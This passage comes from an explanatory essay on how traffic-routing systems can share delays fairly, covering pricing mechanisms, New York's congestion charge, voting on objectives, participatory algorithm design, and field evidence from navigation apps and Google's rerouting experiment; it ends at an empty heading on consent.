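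Lying doesn't help any of them. If Cora reports $7, she takes Ben's place but has to pay $6 for something worth $4 to her. If Ana reports $5, she still pays $4, and if she reports less than $4, she loses a place she wanted at that price. A person's report affects whether they get a place but not what they pay for it, so honesty is each driver's best choice whatever the others do. When everyone is honest, the places go to the people who value them most, and nobody pays more than their place is worth to them.

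In the detour example, this mechanism produces the toll. If one driver on the direct road had stayed at home, one of the 250 on the detour could have taken that place and saved 15 minutes. Each driver on the direct road therefore pays the value of 15 minutes. Drivers on the detour pay nothing, because nobody else's trip would have changed if one of them had stayed at home.

A well-known limit of the mechanism is that its budget generally doesn't balance, because giving the payments back can weaken drivers' incentive to report honestly. If the three drivers shared the $8 equally, each would get $2.67. Cora could then report $5.99, which would raise the price for Ana and Ben and increase her own share to $3.99. This matters less in a large city, where one driver's report hardly changes the price.

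Honesty is also the best policy only when people act alone. Ana and Ben could pay Cora $3 to stay out of the auction, and the price would drop to zero. After paying her, they would be $5 better off between them, and the coordinator would lose all $8 of its revenue.

The main limit on fairness is that people can report only what they are willing to pay. If Cora has the most urgent trip of the three but the least money, the mechanism would still send her the long way, and without a refund she would get nothing in return. Karma avoids this by giving everyone the same budget, but honesty is then no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy, because the right bid depends on what a driver expects to need later.

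### New York's congestion charge

New York has run the largest American test of road pricing since January 2025. Drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times and $2.25 overnight. The charge has survived several lawsuits, including the Trump administration's attempt to end it. In November 2026, the same administration offered $100 million in grants for traffic measures, including similar charges in other cities (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

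The charge is much cruder than a marginal-cost toll. It covers one part of the city, and its peak price is the same on a clear morning as on a jammed one. The revenue goes to public transport rather than back to drivers. In the detour example, a toll without a refund harms most drivers, so New York's charge might seem likely to do the same.

The outcome was different because drivers don't pay the charge on most trips in the region. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities. Average speeds inside the zone were 11 per cent higher than they would have been without the charge. The gain fell from 15 per cent in the first four months to 10 per cent afterwards, probably because some drivers returned once the roads were faster.

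| Type of trip | Increase in average speed |
|---|---|
| Into the zone | 3.7% |
| Within the zone | 4% |
| Out of the zone | 6.2% |
| Entirely outside the zone | 0.4–1.9% |

Drivers outside the zone each gained a little without paying anything, and there are so many of them that their gains make up most of the total. In an earlier version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) estimated that drivers as a whole gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any benefit from the revenue.

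The drivers who pay the charge do much worse. At these average speeds, someone who used to drive for an hour each way saves about two minutes going in and three and a half coming out. That is worth $9 only to a driver who values time at about $96 an hour or more. Drivers also face fewer extreme delays, but many who pay probably still lose overall unless they also benefit from better public transport.

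The results by income depend on what researchers measure. Cook and colleagues found that speeds increased for neighbourhoods at all income levels. The Public Policy Institute (2025) noted that early estimates showed the largest gains in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods. But speeds don't measure how many people stopped making a trip. Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, used mobile phone data to track visits to Manhattan and found no significant change in the overall number. Visits from the lowest-income quarter of neighbourhoods fell by 4.3 per cent, however, while visits from the richer half didn't change. Visits to grocery shops fell by 7.9 per cent and to other shops by 8.5 per cent.

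Both findings can be true. Poorer neighbourhoods may have faster roads while some of their residents go to Manhattan less often. An analysis of travel times alone would miss that second effect, which is the kind of loss compensation is meant to cover.

Before the charge began, opponents and the official environmental assessments expected traffic to move to other areas, such as the neighbourhoods along the Cross Bronx Expressway. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) still warns cities to prepare for more traffic at untolled crossings. But Cook and colleagues found little sign of slower roads outside the zone. The city's health department also saw no increase in pollution near major highways there, according to Warren (*Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*, 2026).

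Researchers disagree about whether New York's congestion charge has made the air inside the zone cleaner. Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) put fine-particle pollution about 13 per cent below what weather and regional trends would predict. The health department attributed no difference to the charge, and Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect. The case for the charge is therefore stronger on travel time than on health.

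New York compensates people mostly in kind. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* describes how bonds backed by the toll are paying for lifts in subway stations and faster work on track signals. The city has also set aside $5 million of the revenue to help small businesses move deliveries to nighttime, according to Khalifeh's *Congestion pricing funds $5 million program for overnight truck deliveries in NYC* (2026). A lift greatly helps a wheelchair user who takes the subway but does nothing for a night-shift cleaner who has to drive.

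Low-income drivers can also get a discount, which at launch halved the daytime charge from the eleventh trip in each calendar month. A driver who entered the zone on 20 days would pay $135 instead of $180, but one who entered ten times or fewer would save nothing. The discount therefore helps regular commuters but does little for occasional shopping trips, which Joseph and colleagues found had declined.

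Poorer residents who take public transport get more help. According to New York City Council's *Fair Fares Is Expanding!*, the city now offers half-price fares to people with incomes up to twice the federal poverty level, or $31,920 for someone living alone. About 1.3 million residents qualify. The council secured the money through the city budget, so the discount is separate from the charge, though it softens the charge's effect.

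### Losses that money does not repair

At $20 an hour, a ten-minute delay costs $3.33. That is fair payment for an ordinary delay, but not for one that makes someone lose a day's wages or reach a hospital too late. A system that pays everyone the average value of lost time will badly undercompensate the few people for whom the delay is a disaster.

Tolls and credits have an advantage here over a fixed rota, because they let a person avoid the loss instead of being paid for it afterwards. A driver on the way to hospital can pay the $5 toll or bid their whole karma balance. Neither helps someone who has run out of money or credits, so a city would still need exemptions for emergencies. A rota could let each driver postpone a few detours.

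Payments are also a poor remedy when the same people always bear the burden. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that payments would satisfy people whose trips are systematically slower under the optimal plan. A family living beside the detour might accept a yearly payment for the noise, but many people would think it wrong for the city to pay for permission to make a child's asthma worse. The city should set limits on some harms before it discusses compensation.

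### Drivers who never get their turn back

Taking turns works for people who keep coming back. The rule that favours whoever has lost the most time can include occasional drivers, since it only needs a record of each person's past gains and losses. But it can't make up the ten minutes lost by a visitor who is sent on the detour once and never returns.

The coordinator could let visitors use the direct road every time. If 100 of the 1,000 drivers are visitors, the other 900 share the 250 daily detours and average about 19.2 minutes, still better than 20. With 250 visitors, the remaining 750 take the detour one day in three and average 20 minutes, so they gain nothing from the scheme. Exempting visitors therefore works while they make up less than a quarter of the traffic. It also gives regular drivers a reason to pose as visitors, which the coordinator can prevent only by checking drivers'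 identities.

### Keeping a record of who bore the burden

To share detours fairly, a coordinator has to keep track of who took them. A full record of routes would show where people work and worship, and which nights they spend away from home. Police or insurers might want it, and a thief could use it to find empty houses.

The schemes differ in how much data they require. A flat toll requires only evidence that a vehicle passed a point and that someone paid, and the city can send everyone the same refund without knowing how they travelled. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that privacy need not be a problem for a rota, because it could reveal only the route a driver took. Over many months, though, those routes reveal a lot about the driver, and the coordinator would have to check which road each car used to enforce the rota.

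Karma doesn't require drivers to tell a central authority their value of time or when they want to arrive, but a driver's daily bids still show which mornings mattered to them. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, drivers report the value of each trip directly, and Wang and Peeta acknowledge that personalised payments raise concerns about privacy and discrimination.

A city can reduce the danger by storing less. To give the fastest routes to the drivers who have lost the most time, the coordinator needs only a running total of minutes lost for each driver. It could update that total after each trip and then delete the route. But a driver who suspects a mistake would then have no record to prove it, so the city might let drivers keep their own copies of the deleted routes.

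## The case for letting the people affected choose the objective

Each answer so far leaves somebody with a choice to make: the limit for a cap, the value of α in a formula that favours the worst-off, or who shares a refund. Engineers can work out how each option would affect travel times, but not which one a city ought to choose.

On the procedural view, the right objective is the one that a fair public process selects. Two well-informed people can agree on every travel time in the detour example and still disagree about whether 250 drivers should lose 10 minutes so that 750 can gain 5. The city can't follow both, because it has only one set of roads and signals. If residents are equals, no engineer, mayor or company has a better claim than anyone else to impose an answer, so everyone should have a fair say in it.

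A strict proceduralist thinks the chosen objective is right because people chose it. A more cautious one thinks only that the losers have good reason to accept it, even if they believe the choice was a mistake. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, use the cautious sense when they call a policy legitimate if the people under it have good reason to support it. The cautious version is easier to defend, because the strict one implies that a city that voted for a plan and then voted to scrap it was right both times.

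A process can give people such a reason only if they can take part, know how each option would affect them, and see the result change the software. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people can tire of taking part when repeated consultations produce no tangible outcomes. People also need some control over which options are on the ballot, because a vote between three plans is little use to someone who wants a fourth. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm.

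Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can design its software alone where everyone already agrees on the measure of success. For example, closing Braess's link shortens every trip, so a city has little need to put it to a vote.

### When majorities go round in circles

Suppose the coordinator in the detour example keeps a fixed list of drivers and always diverts those at the top first. The city proposes diverting either no drivers, 250 or 600, and each driver votes for whichever plan gives them the shorter trip.

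| Place on the list | Trip if nobody is diverted (minutes) | Trip if 250 are diverted | Trip if 600 are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 251–600 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| 601–1,000 | 20 | 15 | 8 |

Diverting 250 drivers beats diverting nobody by 750 votes to 250. Diverting 600 beats diverting 250 by 400 votes to 350, because the first 250 drivers on the list take the detour either way and have no reason to vote. But diverting nobody beats diverting 600 by 600 votes to 400. So whichever of the three plans the city adopts, it would lose a vote against one of the others.

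The official who sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If the first vote is between no detours and 250, and the second is between the winner and 600, the city ends up with 600 detours and a higher total travel time than if the coordinator had done nothing.

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions. When two or more people rank three or more options, no procedure for combining their rankings can meet all five:

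- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.
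- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting breaks the second condition. The Borda rule, a points system that Lee and colleagues used, breaks the last condition. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and none to the last. In their example, one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b wins with 3 points, against 2 for a and 1 for c.

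Now suppose the first voter pretends to like b least and votes a, c, b. All three options get 2 points, and if the city breaks ties alphabetically, a wins, so the first voter gains by lying. Neither voter has changed how they rank a against b, yet b has lost its lead because the first voter moved c.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that opportunities to gain by voting dishonestly are almost unavoidable. Their theorem covers any rule that takes ranked ballots and always names one winner, provided at least three options can win. Either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2021) describes barriers to such lying, including limits on the kinds of preferences people have.

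### Voting on a single number

The most useful of those limits applies when a city has only one number to set. Suppose five residents vote on the maximum number of minutes the coordinator may add to anyone's trip, and they prefer 0, 5, 10, 12 and 20. Each resident's preferences have a single peak, meaning that they like a maximum less the further it moves from their favourite in either direction.

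The middle vote, 10, then wins a majority against any other limit. The resident who wants 10 is joined by the two who want more against any lower limit, and by the two who want less against any higher one. Residents also can't gain by lying. The resident who wants 5 could claim to want 0, but the middle vote would still be 10, and claiming more than 10 would only raise it. If the city used the average instead, claiming 0 would lower the limit from 9.4 to 8.4, closer to what that resident wants.

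This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they require a rule to handle every possible set of preferences. But it does depend on each driver's preferences continuing to fall on either side of the peak. With the fixed list, the 250 drivers at the top like having no detours best but don't care whether 250 or 600 people are diverted, and that indifference is enough to cause the cycle. If the coordinator drew names each morning instead, every driver's average trip would be shortest with 250 detours, so all 1,000 drivers would vote for that plan.

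Voters also need to know what a limit would do, since in the detour example any limit permits either all 250 detours or none.

The method fails when a city sets several weights together. Suppose three groups of equal size must divide 100 points of weight among their interests, and each wants as many as possible for itself.

| Package | Drivers | Bus passengers | Residents beside the road |
|---|---|---|---|
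| A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Bus passengers and residents prefer B to A, drivers and residents prefer C to B, and drivers and bus passengers prefer A to C. The packages don't lie along a line, so there is no middle one to settle on. Even an equal split loses to a split that gives drivers and bus passengers 50 points each and residents nothing.

A city's residents could vote on each number separately, which works if nobody's view of one depends on another. But someone might accept a 10-minute detour only if the city paid them for it, and they can't vote sensibly on the detour before knowing the payment.

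### A food charity that let its members vote

Lee and colleagues tested collective choice at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call when they have food about to expire, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and volunteers deliver it by car. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the food may not reach those who need it most. Dispatchers handled over 100 donations each on busy days and often chose the most convenient option. A fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

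Over a year, 23 participants helped to build a rule for assigning donations. They were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the organisations that received the food. The method had four steps:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The pairs differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since the last delivery.
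2. Software estimated how much weight the participant gave to each feature. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule and then chose whichever model represented them better. Ten chose the software's model and five chose their own.
3. For every new donation, each participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings.
4. The software showed the twelve highest-scoring recipients to a dispatcher, who made the final choice.

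All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role, and their average answers gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, receiving organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Because only three staff took part, each had about five times the influence of a participant from a receiving organisation.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished rule on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with what dispatchers had done.

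| Measure | Dispatchers | Collective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule therefore spread food more evenly without longer drives. But it's unclear how much of this came from the vote. Lee and colleagues attribute some of the old inequality to dispatchers remembering where they had recently sent food. Any software that considered every organisation could have corrected that. The researchers compared the rule with dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a rule that experts had written alone. They had not yet tested the rule on live deliveries.

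The evidence on trust is more direct. All the participants said the charity's openness to different groups made the rule seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her.

The way Lee and colleagues asked people about their values also affected the answers. When one staff member compared pairs of recipients, she focused on travel time, but the scoring rule she wrote favoured poorer areas. She chose the model based on her comparisons as more realistic. A city might therefore get a different objective if it asked residents to rank principles than if it asked them to judge particular trips.

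Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could gain from lying, because each person's model votes on many decisions that the person can't foresee. That is plausible for food donations, but less so for a commuter who takes the same road every morning and knows which answer would keep other cars off it.

### Boston's school timetable

Boston's public schools tried to choose the objective before running the software. The city staggered its schools' start times so that each bus could serve several schools, and the times had barely changed since 1990. Almost three-quarters of high-school students started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers' sleep, while a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00 and often went home in the dark.

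Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the software they built for the school district. Its routing program first allowed the city to remove 50 buses in 2017, saving about $5 million a year. The team then turned to starting times. From 2016, the district had consulted families and staff about their broad values, and four goals came out of this:

- start more high schools after 8:00
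- let fewer elementary schools finish after 4:00
- give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils
- put savings on buses into classrooms.

The district wanted to achieve all four fairly. In December 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously that future timetables should pursue these aims.

The new timetable did very well by those measures. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues put the savings at up to $18 million, though The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) gives $15 million. It also reports that about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular time. Under the old timetable, white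 students had the highest share starting in that hour, at 39 per cent.

The plan would have hurt mainly families with young children. It would have changed the hours of 84 per cent of schools, and moved them by two hours or more at 17 elementary schools, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Some children would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. A school day ending at 1:15 or 1:55 would also have meant paying for more after-school care, which already cost $325 a month per child at one school. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, five city councillors objected, and the district dropped it within about two weeks of the vote.

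One possible explanation for the protest is that privileged parents wanted to keep an advantage. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that the software's designers later showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, though white families made up about 15 per cent of the district. Ito had backed the protest but came to think that most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood its aims.

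But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan. It argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so they would struggle most with an early finish. The district's analysis had compared the times each group received, not how hard it would be for families to adjust to them.

The consultation reached about 10,000 people and covered goals and preferred times, but it did not show them what the goals would do to their own school. Nobody had set the software to strongly penalize large changes. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's time move by more than an hour from one year to the next, which would have capped individual loss. The Regulatory Review notes that more stability would have meant less equity. Families might have chosen that trade-off, but they never had the chance to consider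 it.

Two of the designers tried a different approach in San Francisco, as they describe with Zhen Lian in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Their new software produced a timetable in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes, so officials could change a requirement and see the consequences almost at once. In 2021 the city changed the hours of all 133 schools, saving over $5 million a year. UVA Darden, the business school where one of the designers works, reports that a survey a year later suggested most elementary-school parents and staff approved.

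San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts, and the schools were teaching online, so families had less of a routine to disrupt. Also, officials rather than residents explored the options and made the choice. The result supports showing people consequences before they commit to an objective, but it doesn't test a public vote. *Optimization Meets Participation* finds the same weakness in school zoning, where planners usually ask people for their preferences before showing them any workable map.

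Recent research on AI has not filled that gap. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes that people who contribute parts of an AI system could govern it through a vote like the one in Pittsburgh, but the researchers assembled and ran their systems themselves. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) mapped participatory AI projects and found their documentation uneven, so it is hard to tell how often public involvement changes a system's objective.

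### When the same people always lose

With a fixed list, 750 drivers can vote every year to keep the same 250 on the detour. Everyone has a vote and knows the consequences, so a strict proceduralist has to say the result is right. Anyone who thinks it is wrong is relying on a standard that doesn't come from the vote.

The cautious proceduralist's better answer is to limit what a majority may do. The argument for a public process starts from the claim that residents are equals. That claim also justifies limits on the majority, because people who lose every vote on the same question have little reason to think that the others treat them as equals. One such limit is a cap on individual losses that the majority can't lift. A city could also require drivers to take turns on the detour before it asks how many should take it. This removes the conflict between drivers, but not their conflict with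 the people who live beside the detour.

Requiring a larger majority is a cruder protection. If a plan needed four-fifths of the vote, the 250 could block it, but so could any other group of that size, and the existing arrangement would then stay in place. In Boston, poorer high-school students started school earlier than richer ones under that arrangement.

The plan would still pass if drivers with more to lose got more votes, with one vote for each minute at stake, because such a vote only compares total gains with total losses.

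*Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) shows both the danger of optimising a single objective and a partial remedy. In a simulation of one junction, software trained to minimise the number of times cars stopped kept one road permanently green and the other permanently red, because a car held at a red light counts as only one stop. Korecki and colleagues then trained a separate model for each objective and let approaching drivers vote every five seconds on which to pursue.

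Majority voting gives the winning objective complete control of the traffic signal, while proportional voting gives an objective with 40 per cent of the votes 40 per cent of the weight, so a minority stuck at a red light keeps some influence. Korecki and colleagues report better overall results for speeds, stops and waiting times, but only at a simplified junction with simulated drivers.

### Who gets a vote

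Only drivers approaching the junction vote in that simulation. A pedestrian waiting to cross has no vote, and neither does a driver one street back who will reach the queue in a minute.

Leaving people out can reverse a decision. Drivers in the detour example would approve the plan by 750 votes to 250. Suppose the detour passes through a neighbouring town, where 600 residents use neither road but would have to live with the extra traffic. If they all vote against the plan, it loses by 850 to 750. The drivers and the town can't settle who should vote by holding another vote, because they would first have to agree on who could take part in that one.

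A natural principle is that everyone affected should have a say. Town borders and power companies' service areas are poor guides to who is affected. Strengthening a line can overload another operator's equipment, as the simulations of Germany's grid showed, and that operator's customers may have no vote on the project. But if the principle covers everyone affected even slightly, thousands of people with almost nothing at stake can outvote the few who bear the burden. A regional body could set the objective for the whole network, with a cap to stop the larger towns from pushing their traffic onto a smaller one.

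Even a well-chosen electorate can leave people out in practice. The people who ate the food in Pittsburgh had no vote on who received it. The charity had no contact details for them, and most didn't know how the food reached them, so employees of the receiving organisations spoke on their behalf. In Boston, response rates to the survey on school starting times were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students.

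Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of residents spends several days debating a policy. Organisers can keep recruiting until the sample includes enough poorer families, night-shift workers and people from the next town, which they can't do with an open meeting. People outside the sample would still need a way to challenge the result, such as the override rules that *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) developed with city staff and community groups.

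The organisers must also decide where to draw the sample from. A traffic model can help by showing which streets would gain cars under each plan, whatever town they are in. But if the model leaves out noise and fumes, it may miss the people with the most reason to vote against the detour.

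## What has been measured on city roads

Researchers can rarely compare the same rush hour with and without a coordinator, so most evidence on real cities comes from simulations and roadside counts. The main exception is an experiment Google ran on drivers in ten American cities.

### When most drivers follow an app

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They based the trips on GPS records from private cars and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. In each simulation, a randomly chosen share of cars followed one service's advice. The researchers raised that share from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten and ran each case ten times. The other cars took the fastest route with random errors added, to imitate drivers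 who know the city imperfectly.

In light traffic, the apps usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and more users generally meant a larger reduction. When traffic was close to congestion, the first users helped but later ones often didn't. Florence's emissions were lowest when 70 to 80 per cent of cars followed an app. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone used them, while the benefits of Mapbox and Bing Maps peaked earlier. Rome had the worst results:

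| Service | Share of cars using it when Rome's emissions were lowest | Increase at high adoption, compared with no app users |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
| TomTom Fastest | 40% | 0.5% |
| TomTom Shortest | 60% | none |
| TomTom Eco-routing | 70% | none |

Emissions rose because the apps suggested similar routes for similar requests. When every car followed an app, the cars together used up to 14 per cent fewer stretches of road. Traffic moved towards motorways and main roads, which make up about 6 per cent of the network. These roads' share of emissions rose from 18 to 36 per cent in Florence and from 10 to 26 per cent in Milan. The extra noise and fumes would affect people who live beside them, often on the edge of the city.

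The exact turning points are uncertain because Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and couldn't react to jams their own users caused. A live app would reroute some of those drivers. The researchers still expect that repeated feedback between apps and drivers would make the concentration worse.

Google's researchers found a clearer benefit in Salt Lake City. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated a day in December 2020 and gave some cars the fastest route in current traffic instead of their usual one. Those cars saved an average of 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their emissions. Among drivers whose route changed, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 per cent, which suggests that about half the cars given the fastest route were already taking it.

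But these figures cover only the cars that received the advice, so the effect on everyone else is unknown. The simulation also used light pandemic traffic. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once congestion returned, but the results from Rome suggest that this depends on how many drivers follow the advice.

### Cars that leave the main road

In the Italian simulations, apps moved cars onto main roads, but many American towns complain that apps send cars onto side streets. The difference may lie in how drivers chose routes before they had apps. Simulated drivers without apps made random errors that spread them across the city, whereas real commuters often followed road signs and stayed on the motorway even when a side street was faster.

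Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, looked for this change along the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles. On 10 March 2014, freeway traffic began to slow at about 3:30 p.m. Between 4 and 5 p.m., driving the freeway took almost the same time as driving each of four parallel routes on local roads, as user equilibrium predicts.

Over the next few years, more cars left the freeway at exits that apps commonly suggested. Between 2013 and 2017, the typical rush-hour flow in March rose by half at the Michillinda Avenue exit and tripled at Baldwin Avenue. Trips on the parallel routes became about 20 per cent slower between 2014 and 2015, adding around five minutes. The freeway trip stayed at about 15 minutes.

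So people who already used the local roads lost time, and the data showed no time savings for people on the freeway. Cabannes suggests that too few cars may have left the freeway to make a difference on such a large road, or that other people may have started driving once there was space, an effect known as induced demand.

Roadside counters can't show where a car is going, so their counts don't prove that apps caused the increase. Cabannes thinks local growth is unlikely to explain all of it. Data that track individual cars are better evidence of through traffic, though they also don't show whether a driver used an app. In Fremont, California, a 2019 study using such data found that 10 per cent of the afternoon traffic that would normally take the I-680 freeway used two local roads instead.

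Navigation apps can also delay drivers who stay on the main route. Alexandre Bayen, the Berkeley engineer who supervised Cabannes's research, simulated a freeway accident with and without the apps. When 20 per cent of drivers used them, queues built up at the exits and slowed the freeway, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). KALW (2017) described a similar problem where a Waze shortcut rejoins the main road. The merging cars create stop-start traffic for drivers who never left it, and the Waze users end up waiting at the same light.

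### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, has about 9,200 residents and lies a mile west of the George Washington Bridge. Drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades, but its mayor said traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. Engineers design that type of road for fewer than 6,300 a day. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reported that the borough's police chief blamed navigation apps and said his 18 officers could not cope.

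In January 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets to most outsiders during rush hours. The closures protected residents, but local shops soon complained of losing customers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018). A woman from a nearby town sued, arguing that the borough had restricted her access to public roads.

A state court struck down the closures that August. According to the opinion published by New Jersey Courts, the closures affected a state road and Leonia had not obtained the transport department's approval. CBS News reported that the judge also told the borough to notify Waze and other apps, which still showed the streets as off limits. Leonia passed revised rules within weeks and later won an appeal. The appeals court found the department's investigation inadequate, according to CBS News' *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over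 Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets*.

UC ITS's *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a University of California policy brief, describes other towns that add stop signs, speed bumps and turning restrictions in the hope that apps will stop recommending their streets. However, speed bumps slow residents as much as they slow commuters.

Cabannes uses a simple model of Fremont to illustrate the drawback of slowing local roads. At first, 80 per cent of commuters use the freeway, and both it and the local route take 24 units of time. The city then adds 5 units of delay to the local route. Only another 5 per cent of commuters switch to the freeway, and both routes now take 25 units. If the city could keep commuters off the local route without slowing anyone else, the local trip would take 9 units.

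A mistake in an app can have the same effect as a real shortcut. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9 as closed and sent drivers down a single-track country road. Residents of three Perthshire villages could not leave their homes, according to Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*. The disruption to the villagers helped nobody, since the main road was open.

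### Google's ten-city experiment

Google has also tested whether an app can reduce congestion by not always putting the individual driver first. For six months, it steered some trips away from congested roads in ten American cities. Arora and Kreidieh describe this as the first large-scale study of its kind on real roads.

Google chose about 100 congested road segments in each city. It used a switchback experiment, which turns a change on and off for a whole city on alternating days and compares the results. Giving the new routes to a random half of drivers would have understated the effect, because the other half use the same roads and would also have benefited from the detours.

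A navigation app gives each route a score, based largely on its expected travel time, and recommends the route with the lowest score. On treatment days, Google changed the scores of the chosen segments so that the app would prefer alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. Suppose a motorway route takes 20 minutes and an alternative takes 20 and a half. If the app adds a minute to the motorway's score, it compares 21 with 20 and a half and recommends the alternative. If the alternative took 22 minutes, the app would still recommend the motorway.

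As long as the app predicts travel times correctly, a small added penalty therefore limits a driver's loss to the amount added along the route. Arora and Kreidieh do not give that amount.

This method can help even if it moves very few cars. In Pigou's case, sending 20 of the 1,000 drivers down the longer road cuts the direct trip from 20 minutes to 19.6. That saves 392 minutes, or 2 per cent of the total travel time, and the 20 drivers' trips take no longer than at equilibrium. In the detour example, a small added penalty would not divert any drivers, because the detour takes at least 10 minutes longer than the direct road.

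Google altered the recommended route for under 2 per cent of the trips it observed. The typical effects were small but measurable:

| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Speed on the chosen segments | about +2% |
| Fuel consumption rate on the chosen segments | −0.5% to −1% |
| Speed on all affected segments | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments at peak times | about +0.5% |

The affected segments include roads that gained traffic as well as those that lost it. Interia Motoryzacja's *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach* reports that speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 4.6 per cent in Los Angeles and 3.3 per cent in Atlanta. It also reports that whole trips took 0.7 per cent less time on average, or about 13 seconds less on a half-hour drive.

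### What happened to the diverted drivers

The published accounts cover the roads in much more detail than the drivers Google diverted. Arora and Kreidieh say that the alternative routes took a similar time, but they give no figure for the diverted drivers' extra travel time. Interia Motoryzacja describes one case in San Francisco, where Google sent some drivers from US 101 to Interstate 280. Those who stayed on US 101 saved tens of seconds, while those who switched hardly noticed a difference.

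That is reassuring, but we can't tell from an average for one pair of roads whether a few drivers lost much more. Suppose half-hour trips became 13 seconds shorter on average, but the 2 per cent of drivers who switched each lost five minutes. The other 98 per cent would need to gain only about 19 seconds each. Google's preference for routes with similar times makes such large losses unlikely. To rule them out, Google would need to publish how the diverted drivers' losses were distributed, including how often the same person lost time.

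The effect on streets that received traffic is also only partly clear. In Atlanta, cars moved from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each of which took a small share. Arora and Kreidieh report that speeds stayed up on these roads even with more vehicles. Because Google chose similar types of road, the experiment should have avoided most of the harm that Leonia suffered.

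But traffic that flows smoothly can still bother the people beside it. Arora and Kreidieh give no results for noise, crashes or how long pedestrians wait to cross. They conclude that the gains benefit all road users, but their figures don't establish this. An average rise of 0.35 per cent could include some roads that became slower, and it doesn't measure the effects on residents who don't drive.

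### The dispute over consent

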